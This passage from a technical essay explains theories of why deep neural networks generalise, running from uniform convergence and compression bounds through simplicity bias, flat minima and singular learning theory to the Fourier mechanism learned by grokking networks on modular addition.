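For each input, the useful coordinates add 4 to the score for the correct label. On a training example, the stored noise matches the example's own noise and adds about 32 more. A new input's noise doesn't match the stored noise. If there are a thousand times as many noise coordinates as training examples, the noise typically moves the score by about 1, so the score stays near 4 and the classifier labels the input correctly.

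Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, makes the stored noise subtract 32 from the scores instead of adding 32. The scores fall to about −28, and the classifier gets every example in the reversed dataset wrong. Yet this dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetrical.

A uniform bound may ignore a fraction δ of datasets, but it must ignore the same datasets for every function. If δ is small, some dataset and its twin must both remain. The function learned from the first has a true error near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the second, so no bound that covers both datasets can be much below 100 percentage points. Restricting the bound to functions that training can produce doesn't help, because training produced this function.

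Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius. It classified nearly all new points correctly, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified every one. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities around the training data that rarely matter for new inputs. Their proofs cover only the examples they constructed, and do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks with explicit regularisation.

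This is consistent with the theorem about capacity. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general yet unable to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the bound could apply to a stand-in for the learned function. For any stand-in q, the gap of the learned function h splits into three parts:

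$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) = [R(h) - R(q)] + [R(q) - \hat{R}(q)] + [\hat{R}(q) - \hat{R}(h)]$$

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part, the gap of q. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, they took q to be the solution the same procedure would have reached with noiseless labels. They proved that uniform convergence fails for h but holds for q, and bounded the other parts with separate arguments.

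In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a different repair, which was to consider only functions that fit the current data exactly. This removes the twin dataset from the argument, because the function learned from the original dataset does not fit the twin. For linear regression on normally distributed data, their bounds are tight enough to explain why fitting the data exactly does no harm.

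These replies show that Nagarajan and Kolter's examples do not make uniform convergence useless. But the replies apply to settings where someone can write down the noise-free solution or the exact distribution of the inputs, and nobody can do that for photographs or text.

### Counting bits instead of functions

The bounds so far grow with the range of functions a network might have computed. We could instead use a bound that grows with the number of bits needed to write down the function it did compute.

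Fix a code before seeing the data, and choose one in which no description is the beginning of another. If C(h) is the number of bits in the description of h, then the quantities $2^{-C(h)}$ add up to at most 1 over all the functions that the code can describe. We can therefore share out the permitted probability of failure, giving each function δ multiplied by $2^{-C(h)}$. Functions with short descriptions get a large share and those with long descriptions a tiny one. Putting each share into Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

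$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every function at once. The number of functions has disappeared, and the list may be infinite.

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a function that can be encoded in 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 0.08 above its training error. The bound on this gap rises to 0.24 for 10,000 bits and 2.4 for a million, which is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound becomes vacuous at about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes.

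The bound holds for any code we fix in advance, though a badly chosen code makes it loose. The proof would fail if we invented a code after training to give the trained network a one-bit description. If the code's descriptions do not mark where they end, we have to add 2 ln C(h) to the numerator, but at 10,000 bits this adds only 18 to a total of about 6,900.

This bound can distinguish between the networks in the random-label experiment. Each random label among ten classes contains about 3.3 bits of information, so a function that reproduces 50,000 of them needs at least 166,000 bits on average, in any code fixed beforehand. With that length the limit is 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that misclassifies nine out of ten new images. A network with the same architecture that has learned real patterns from the natural labels may have a much shorter description. Wilson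 emphasises this because the bound predates Zhang and colleagues' proposal of exactly this test, that a measure of generalisation should differ between natural and random labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution over functions. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) We fix a distribution P before seeing the data, in place of the code, and training gives us another distribution, Q. The cost is then roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far training moved us from where we started:

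$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_h Q(h) \ln \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

This takes the place of C(h) ln 2, and the limit applies to the average error of functions drawn from Q.

The gain comes from not having to specify details that do not matter. Suppose one exact setting of the weights takes 10,000 bits to describe, but $2^{4000}$ settings with descriptions of that length work equally well. If Q spreads its probability evenly over them, only 6,000 bits are needed, and in the earlier case with 60,000 examples the limit falls from 0.24 to about 0.19. Networks whose weights we can disturb without raising the loss therefore take fewer bits to describe.

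### The bounds on real networks

Before bounds were tight enough to be informative, researchers could still test whether the quantities in them rose and fell with the generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks with varied settings and compared over 40 measures. Several measures based on the size of the weights tended to fall as the gap grew. Measures of how far the weights could be disturbed without harming performance, which are related to PAC-Bayes, did best. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected that good average results can hide complete failures. They tested whether each measure kept working whichever training setting they changed, and every measure failed in some cases. Their standard is close to Woodward's,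 since a quantity that stops tracking the gap when the width of the network changes is a poor candidate for the gap's cause.

A useful guarantee requires severe compression. If we store the small Inception network's 1.6 million weights as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the description takes 53 million bits, and with 50,000 examples the limit on its error is about 1,900 per cent. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues got a much lower limit by restricting training to a small subspace of the possible weights and rounding the result. Wilson reports that they proved, with at least 95 per cent probability, an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. To get a limit that low from the simple formula above, we would need a description of at most about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, even with no training errors.

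The simple proof assumes a bounded loss and independent examples, but language models are usually trained with an unbounded loss, and neighbouring words depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues treated whole documents as the examples and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 849 million weights. They conceded in a later paper that models compressed this heavily produce poor text. Counting individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of documents gave them far more examples to divide by, so they could compress less. They then obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2 with 70 billion weights, although a non-vacuous bound can still be far above the measured loss.

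Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, asked why larger models have smaller generalisation gaps. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation increase the number of weights and the number of training tokens together, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. If each weight takes up 4 bits, the model's description takes up 0.2 bits per training token whatever the model's size, so the square root in the simple formula stays at about 0.26. Finzi and colleagues therefore needed a finer bound that also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token and how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are rounded. Both quantities shrink as models grow, so the bound on the gap shrinks too.

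### Wilson's case that nothing needs rethinking

In the classical picture, a network large enough to fit noise should be on the rising side of the U-shaped curve. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that the curve can turn down again, a pattern called double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new data fell, rose as the model neared the size needed to fit the training data exactly, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

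Fitting a straight line through two points shows why predictions can be badly wrong at the threshold. A line has two adjustable numbers, so only one line fits both points exactly. If the inputs are 1.00 and 1.01 and noise has made the labels 1.0 and 1.2, the slope has to be 20, and the prediction at 2 is 21. A model with more adjustable numbers has infinitely many exact fits, some of which have less extreme weights. The second descent occurs if the fitting procedure tends to produce one of these less extreme fits.

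Wilson argues that neither double descent nor benign overfitting is special to deep networks. Benign overfitting means that a model can fit noise exactly and still generalise well on structured data. He reproduces double descent, which physicists had described by 1989, with a linear model. He reproduces benign overfitting with his penalised polynomial, now of degree 150, which fits simple data with a simple curve but can also bend enough to fit pure noise. When he randomises some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process, an older statistical method, behaves much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did.

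This part of his case is convincing. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that a linear method with no regularisation could fit MNIST exactly and get only 1.2 per cent of new digits wrong. There is some dispute about whether double descent is one phenomenon. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, later critics found that for several of the simpler methods, the second descent disappears and the error curve is U-shaped again if we count effective parameters, though the critics did not examine deep networks.

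Wilson also holds that PAC-Bayes and the countable bound remove the mystery of why deep networks generalise. He has a good case for networks trained on clean labels, because the bounds are informative for some of these networks and vacuous for networks that fit random labels. The bounds work less well when a network fits a mixture of pattern and noise.

Suppose there are two classes and 60,000 examples, and a tenth of the labels are wrong at random. Any function that fits all the examples must encode which labels are wrong, and that takes at least 28,000 bits on average. The bound on its error is then about 40 per cent at best, even if the true error is close to 10 per cent, the lowest achievable on labels like these. A rule that ignored the noise and could be written in 1,000 bits would have a bound of about 18 per cent, but, like Negrea and colleagues' stand-in, it is a different function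 from the one that fits every label. The countable bound rises with the noise, as it should, but it can't show that the overfitting was benign.

### Certifying a network and explaining it

A tight guarantee need not be an explanation. If we test a finished network on 10,000 new images, we can conclude from Hoeffding's inequality, with 99 per cent confidence, that its true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the error we measured. This bound is much tighter than any compression bound, and it also holds for networks that nobody can compress. But passing the test is not the reason the network generalises.

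A compression bound is a better explanation because it links success on new inputs to a property of the function, its short description. There are so few short descriptions that any of them is very unlikely to fit 60,000 examples by luck. This is at least part of why a particular network is right on new inputs similar to its training examples.

A short description of a network can guarantee that it generalises, but a network may also generalise when we have found no such description, as almost every network did before researchers learned to compress them. The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network. If compression changes the outputs, or if we have to train in a special way to make compression possible, we still need an argument that the original network succeeds for the same reason. Simon and colleagues prefer theories that accurately predict average behaviour to bounds on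 the worst case, partly because we lack bounds that come close to what networks actually do.

The bound also cannot explain why training on photographs of cats and lorries produced a compressible function when the same architecture and procedure could produce an incompressible one. We train the network, measure how far it compresses and put the number into the formula, which would apply equally well if the network had come from a different procedure or a lucky guess. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues make this assumption, citing the great amount of structure in real data.

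Structure in the data makes a short description possible, but training still has to find it among the longer ones that fit the data equally well. In Wilson's polynomial example, it does so because he explicitly penalised higher powers. Most deep networks are trained without such a penalty, and Wilson accepts that their implicit preference works differently. He offers evidence that larger networks tend to reach more compressible solutions, and calls the reason "a fascinating open question".

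## Explaining generalisation by a preference for simple functions

Training may find simple functions, meaning those with short descriptions, because most of the weight settings that fit the data compute such functions. If so, even picking one of these settings at random would usually produce a simple function. A rival view is that gradient descent itself is biased towards simple functions. Researchers call either tendency a simplicity bias. On either view, we still need a reason to expect simple functions to be right on new inputs.

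### Most weight settings compute simple functions

Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with four possible values. If a function requires particular values for only 20 of the weights, the other 80 are free and $4^{80}$ settings compute it. A function that requires particular values for 60 weights has only $4^{40}$ settings. A random setting of the weights is $4^{40}$, or about $10^{24}$, times as likely to compute the first function as the second. Real networks also have free weights. For instance, if a unit outputs zero for every input, the weights on its outgoing connections make no difference.

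In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis drew weights at random and recorded which function each network computed. They used functions that give a yes or no for every combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits, and there are about $3 \times 10^{38}$ such functions. If all of them were equally likely, a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, the probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity:

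$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here a and b are constants, and K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length, based on how far the string can be compressed by reusing earlier patterns.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, noted that despite this evidence, some other property of the networks might explain why they generalised well, because nobody had been able to change the strength of the bias much. They therefore used tanh units, for which a wider spread of random weights weakens the bias. They trained networks with ten layers of 40 units to fit 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64.

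About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the half of the data used for training, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than guessing on the other half. Networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 generalised much better on simple target functions than networks with a standard deviation of 8, but both did badly on very complex targets.

The networks with the wider spread still had a strong bias, with their simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every extra bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. If the probability halves only with every second bit, complex functions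 are more likely overall. Between 40 and 60 bits, the number of functions grows about a millionfold while the probability of each falls only about a thousandfold, so functions of 60 bits are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of 40. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version, reports that the bias in ordinary networks exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions.

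They also used the bias to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs has a chance of about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ of fitting m random examples, so one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. For each level of complexity, they calculated this chance for the functions with the lowest error and multiplied it by the probability that a random network has that complexity. The result closely matched the range of complexities that gradient descent produced, for three targets and several sizes of training set.

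In another test, they discarded every learned function above a complexity limit. The unbiased learner's error rose steadily as they raised the limit, as we would expect from a classical bound based on the number of functions. For the strongly biased network, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the error. A network can therefore have access to a huge class of functions without the higher error that the classical bound would lead us to expect, provided it rarely learns complicated ones.

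The evidence from images is weaker. On small training sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights again made generalisation worse, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the probabilities needed for the same prediction. Changing the spread also affects both which functions are likely before training and where gradient descent starts and how it proceeds. Separating these effects requires a learner that does not use gradient descent.

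### Choosing at random among the networks that fit

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) mathematically analyses a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data to a chosen precision. Nobody could run this procedure on a large network, but any generalisation it achieves must come from the architecture and the data.

They assume that a small network, with w units in each of d layers, computes the true function. The learner uses a larger network with W units in each of D layers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that with high probability its error on new inputs is at most about

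$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where n is the number of examples. For a small network of three layers of ten units inside a large one of ten layers of 1,000, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about ten million weights.

The proof compares two volumes of weight settings. We can make a large network do the same as the small one by copying the small network into ten units of each layer and keeping the other 990 silent. The silent units need very negative biases and only tiny weights on their connections from the copied units. The weights leading out of the silent units can then take any value, so about 990,000 of the million weights between two layers are free and only 10,000 are constrained. The constrained weights also need a little room to vary, because otherwise the set of good settings would have no volume. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by allowing each weight only a finite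 list of values.

But a setting with an error of at least t fits n random examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$. The expected volume of bad settings that fit therefore shrinks exponentially with n, while the volume of good ones stays above a fixed minimum. With enough examples, nearly all the settings that fit are good.

The result is weaker for noisy labels. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error settles at around Wε, where W is the network's width, for a suitable depth and number of examples. In a network 1,000 units wide, this guarantee is empty once about one label in a thousand is wrong, even before counting the constants. Networks in practice tolerate much more noise.

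### What gradient descent adds

In simple models, we can calculate which solution gradient descent reaches. Suppose we train a linear model whose two weights must satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The settings (5, 0) and (1, 2) both work. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the inputs, which are 1 and 2, so if we start from (0, 0) the weights stay in that ratio and end at (1, 2). Of all the exact solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. The architecture allows every solution, so the preference for this one comes from gradient descent and its starting point. No equally general result describes where training ends for deep networks.

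The two explanations can be compared by checking whether gradient descent finds the same functions as random choice. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and three colleagues estimated how likely a randomly chosen network that fits the training data was to compute a given function, and how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples for each step, found it. The two probabilities were roughly equal for many datasets and architectures. However, Madhow and Wang cite two results that count against a purely architectural explanation. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found settings in which widening a network helped SGD but not random choice. Yotam Alexander and colleagues showed that gradient methods can do better than random choice in matrix factorisation, the task of filling in a table by writing it as a product of smaller ones.

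In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD and a small step size, all the networks fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training data, but accuracy on new images was 85.0 per cent for those with the smallest starting weights and 58.6 per cent for those with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this difference almost unchanged. With Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy on new images varied by only 4.3 percentage points. The variation disappeared with a well-tuned version of SGD that used larger steps and a penalty on large weights, and accuracy reached 94.2 per cent.

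Das and colleagues ask whether the simplicity bias of random networks survives training. But their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard spread, so multiplying a layer's starting weights by ten hardly changes which class an untrained network outputs. The networks therefore began with nearly the same preference among functions, and the 26-point gap must have come mainly from training, where larger weights reduce the effect of each step.

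Even the worst of these networks did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' view that the architecture explains why networks generalise at all, while other factors explain how well they generalise. But the difference between 59 and 94 per cent is large enough that it also needs explaining.

### Flat minima

If gradient descent has a preference, it may be for flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that such solutions should generalise because their weights take fewer bits to describe. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues found that training with small batches of examples led to flatter minima and better generalisation than using large batches. A plausible reason is that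 the noise in small batches moves the weights out of narrow minima.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that we can change the flatness of a minimum without changing the function the network computes. For example, a network with one unit and two weights might multiply its input by a, replace negative results with zero and multiply by b. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 100, b = 0.01 compute the same function. If we add 0.01 to both weights, the first network's output rises by about 2 per cent, but the second network's output doubles. The second minimum is therefore much sharper, even though both original networks are right on the same new inputs.

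We could instead measure the disturbance in proportion to each weight. Raising both weights by 1 per cent changes the two outputs equally, which deals with this kind of rescaling. We could also count all the weight settings that compute a function, including the rescaled copies, as the random-sampling experiments do. The objection doesn't show that gradient descent ever reaches the artificially sharp copies. If it rarely does, flatness might still predict which trained networks generalise. But flatness could not be the reason they generalise, because we can remove it without affecting generalisation.

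### Singular learning theory

Minima in deep networks are often shaped like valleys rather than bowls, as the essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* describes. The weights can change along the floor of a valley without changing the function the network computes. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures the volume of low-loss weights around such a minimum.

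A model with two weights might have the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, whose minimum is bowl-shaped, or $w_1^2$, whose minimum is a valley because $w_2$ has no effect. Lowering the maximum acceptable loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the area of acceptable settings 100 times smaller in the bowl but only ten times smaller in the valley. In general, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where λ is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley. A solution with a low λ has more settings near it with almost the same loss. For a bowl in d dimensions λ is d/2, and it can be much lower where valleys meet.

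The theory applies λ to Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every weight setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts each example. After n examples, it has nearly ruled out settings whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum, which leaves a volume of roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the total probability around a solution is its free energy, and for large n this is approximately

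$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where L is the average loss at the solution. The learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises solutions with few settings around them.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss higher by 0.001 than a complex one, and a λ lower by 50. With 100,000 examples, the simple solution is worse by 100 on the first term but better by about 576 on the second, so the learner favours it. With a million examples, it is worse by 1,000 and better by only 691. The balance tips when

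$$0.001\,n = 50 \ln n$$

which happens at about 671,000 examples. Beyond that point the learner switches to the complex solution. Researchers have looked for similar switches during the training of small networks.

The theory assumes a Bayesian learner that weighs all the settings at once, but gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. The essay calls this the biggest source of doubt. Das and colleagues' results add to that doubt, because they found that the size of the starting weights still mattered after 5,000 passes through the data, which would not happen if the network were sampling from the Bayesian probabilities.

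The standard theory also assumes that some weight setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, which never happens with photographs or text. Its formula holds in the limit of unlimited data for a model of fixed size, whereas many networks have more weights than training examples. And λ is extremely hard to calculate for a realistic network. The trade-off between fit and volume may still be a good guide to what training does, but that has to be tested by experiment because we cannot derive it from the formula.

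### Why a simple function should be right

Even a proof that training always produces simple functions would not explain why those functions are right on new inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning skip this step. Researchers identify a preference in the learning procedure, such as one for small weights or smooth functions, and interpret it as a preference for simplicity. They then defend this preference by appealing to Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

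Classical learning theory gave a reason to use simple classes of functions. Its theorem about capacity holds for any true function, simple or not. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no comparable theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to its success on new inputs. *Deep lifts* doesn't provide one either, since its main theorems assume that a small network computes, or nearly computes, the true function.

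It is also unclear what makes a function simple. Suppose we describe objects by whether they are red and whether they are round. "Round" is then a short description, and "either red or round but not both" is a longer one. But we could invent the word "rund" for the longer one, and describe objects by whether they are red and whether they are rund. Then "rund" is short, and "round" becomes "either red or rund but not both". Which description is shorter depends on the language, and neither language is simpler in itself.

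A standard reply is that for any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. This constant matters little for very long descriptions, but a translator could easily be longer than the 128-bit strings in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. They report similar results with other complexity measures, which is some evidence that their finding does not depend on one choice of measure. Still, their measure relies on listing the 128 input combinations in a natural order. If we shuffled the list, the function that copies the first input would look almost random. We therefore have to justify preferring functions that are simple in a particular language. For a network, that language depends on its architecture and on how we encode its inputs.

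The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no such preference can be good for every possible task. Two new inputs that can each be labelled yes or no have four possible labellings. Across these four, a learner that predicts yes for both inputs gets two, one, one and none right, an average of one out of two. Any other pair of predictions has the same average. So if all labellings of the unseen inputs are equally likely, every learner does as well as guessing on average, and a preference for simple functions must lose as much accuracy on some tasks as it gains on others.

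This result has less force than it seems, because almost all the labellings in the average are random noise, and we have no reason to think the tasks people care about resemble them. The theorem also does not rule out general guarantees. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that classical theory can guarantee that a learner will find nearly the best function in any class of finite capacity, though we must choose a class that contains a good one. But to explain a network's success by its simplicity bias, we have to show that its data come from the kind of task on which the bias helps.

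Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise. We could assume that the world is simple. They find this too strong, and we cannot support it by citing the success of machine learning if that success is what we want to explain. We could say that the data are simple because of how people collect and classify them, although this applies less well to text collected in bulk from the internet. Or we could look for the structure that matters in each domain, as *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* does for photographs with the statistical relations among their pixels. The last approach provides no general principle, but it is the easiest to test.

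In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested networks' preference for simple functions by changing the function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The usual function, which replaces negative sums with zero, contributes to this preference. A search procedure redrew the function as a curve with about 50 adjustable points, trained new networks with it, and kept changes that improved accuracy on held-out data. The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

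For image classification, the search found almost nothing better. Starting from the usual function, it found a smoother version very similar to one that engineers already use. But when the network had to output the digit in the same images as a number, which was then rounded to the nearest digit, the new functions clearly improved accuracy, and more complex networks were more accurate. A written 3 looks more like an 8 than a 4, but as a number it is closer to 4, so a network has to make abrupt jumps between similar pictures. Only the encoding of the answer differs between the two tasks, so the change in results is what we would expect if simplicity depends on the language of description.

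The experiments also covered 16 datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, where a small change such as a different day of the week can change the answer completely. Ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that splits the data by a series of questions, but networks with the new functions caught up. On some of these datasets the simpler networks were still the most accurate, so the type of data alone doesn't determine which bias is best. The gains on image classification were tiny, which suggests that the larger gains elsewhere reflect a real mismatch between ordinary networks' bias and the data, and not just the improvement that any search for better accuracy might find. Complexity doesn't fully explain accuracy, though, since networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy on one set of images.

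A preference for simple functions can also help on familiar inputs and hurt on others. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is suspect because it probably relies on superficial cues that hold only in the training distribution. Word overlap is a simpler cue than grammar, so the preference that explains a network's success on new MNLI items may also explain its failure when the subject and object are swapped.

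The bias also doesn't determine which function a particular run will produce. When Mingard and colleagues trained a thousand networks on the same examples of one target function, the networks learned many different functions, some simpler than the target and some more complex. We have to examine an individual network to find out which function it computes and how.

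## Explaining one small network in full: modular addition

Researchers have examined individual networks especially closely on one task, addition modulo p. It works like ordinary addition, except that the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again. On a clock, where p is 12, nine plus five is two. If p is 113, then 100 + 50 is 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions for this p, and we know the right answer to every one.

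### A delayed jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the networks on a randomly chosen part of each table and tested them on the rest.

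The best-known example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is modular division, with half the table used as training data. The network fitted the training data almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly rose until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. This delayed jump is called "grokking". Anyone who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

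The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on the two parts of the table rose closer together. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to the training procedure. The division example did not use weight decay.

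### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using strong weight decay and 30 per cent of the pairs (about 3,830). The network soon fitted these training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other 8,900 or so jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

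The network first replaces each number with a list of 128 values, called its embedding. Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, then combine the embeddings of a and b. The result passes through 512 hidden units, and a final set of weights turns their activations into a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

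Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, we can place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. If we write w for 2πk/p, the embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on the circle. The attention heads and hidden units then combine the two positions according to the standard identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

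$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

These give the position of the sum. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because adding 113 to the sum turns the angle through exactly k full circles. Finally, the network compares this position with that of each possible answer c:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the final weights can store them. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results, so the score for c is

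$$S(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

where each α is a positive number that says how much a frequency counts. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the right answer.

A single frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers on either side of it score 0.9985, so a tiny error could put a wrong answer first. Using another frequency only changes which wrong answers score close to 1. With k = 14, they are the ones 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. But with k = 35, those same answers score −0.99, because 35 × 8 = 280 is almost two and a half turns. Adding the scores from both frequencies therefore separates answers that score almost the same on one of them.

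The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we give them equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −1.97. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 16 away and scores 2.59, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Any list of 113 values is a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56, plus a constant, and a Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Nanda and colleagues applied this to the embeddings and found only six strong frequencies, five of which were used by later parts of the network. A sine and a cosine at each of those five frequencies also reproduced the weights between the hidden units and the scores, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent.

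If the account is right, the hidden activations should contain cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). The first identity requires its two products to have equal and opposite weights, and the measured weights for frequency 14 were 44.6 and −43.6. Across all five frequencies, the predicted waves accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the relevant combinations of activations. The formula for S(c) accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

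Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. In the hidden activations, keeping only the ten predicted combinations halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all answers as equally likely. When they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency each, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

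This is strong evidence about what the hidden units output and how the scores depend on it, but the evidence about how the network multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb) is weaker. The hidden units can only add up their inputs and replace negative sums with zero, so they can't multiply directly. Ablating the scores reveals little about the multiplication because it changes them after the network has computed them. Most of the later disagreement is about how the network multiplies.

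Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study earlier stages of training. They measured how well the five frequencies worked on their own and found that the mechanism had been forming gradually for thousands of passes before the jump, although accuracy had not shown it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls grokking the setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated measures of this kind.

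### Why the algorithm is right on new pairs

A network could also fit the training data with a lookup table of 3,830 answers. But the entry for 100 + 50 does not help with 99 + 51, although both sums are 37 modulo 113. On pairs outside the table, the network's accuracy would be no better than chance, about 1 in 113.

The Fourier algorithm stores a position for each number on each of five circles, and nothing about individual pairs. Every number appears in about 68 training pairs, so training can determine these positions without using the pair we want to test. The trigonometric identities hold for any two angles, so once every number has its correct position, the right answer gets the highest score for all 12,769 pairs, whether or not they were in the training data.

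This argument applies to the exact algorithm, which the network only approximates. A lead of 2.41 leaves room for errors, but to prove that the network is always right we would have to show that no error is large enough to overturn the lead. With so few pairs, it is easier to test them all. We can therefore know that the network is right without the explanation, but we need it to understand why fitting 30 per cent of the table also produced the other 70.

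### The clock and the pizza

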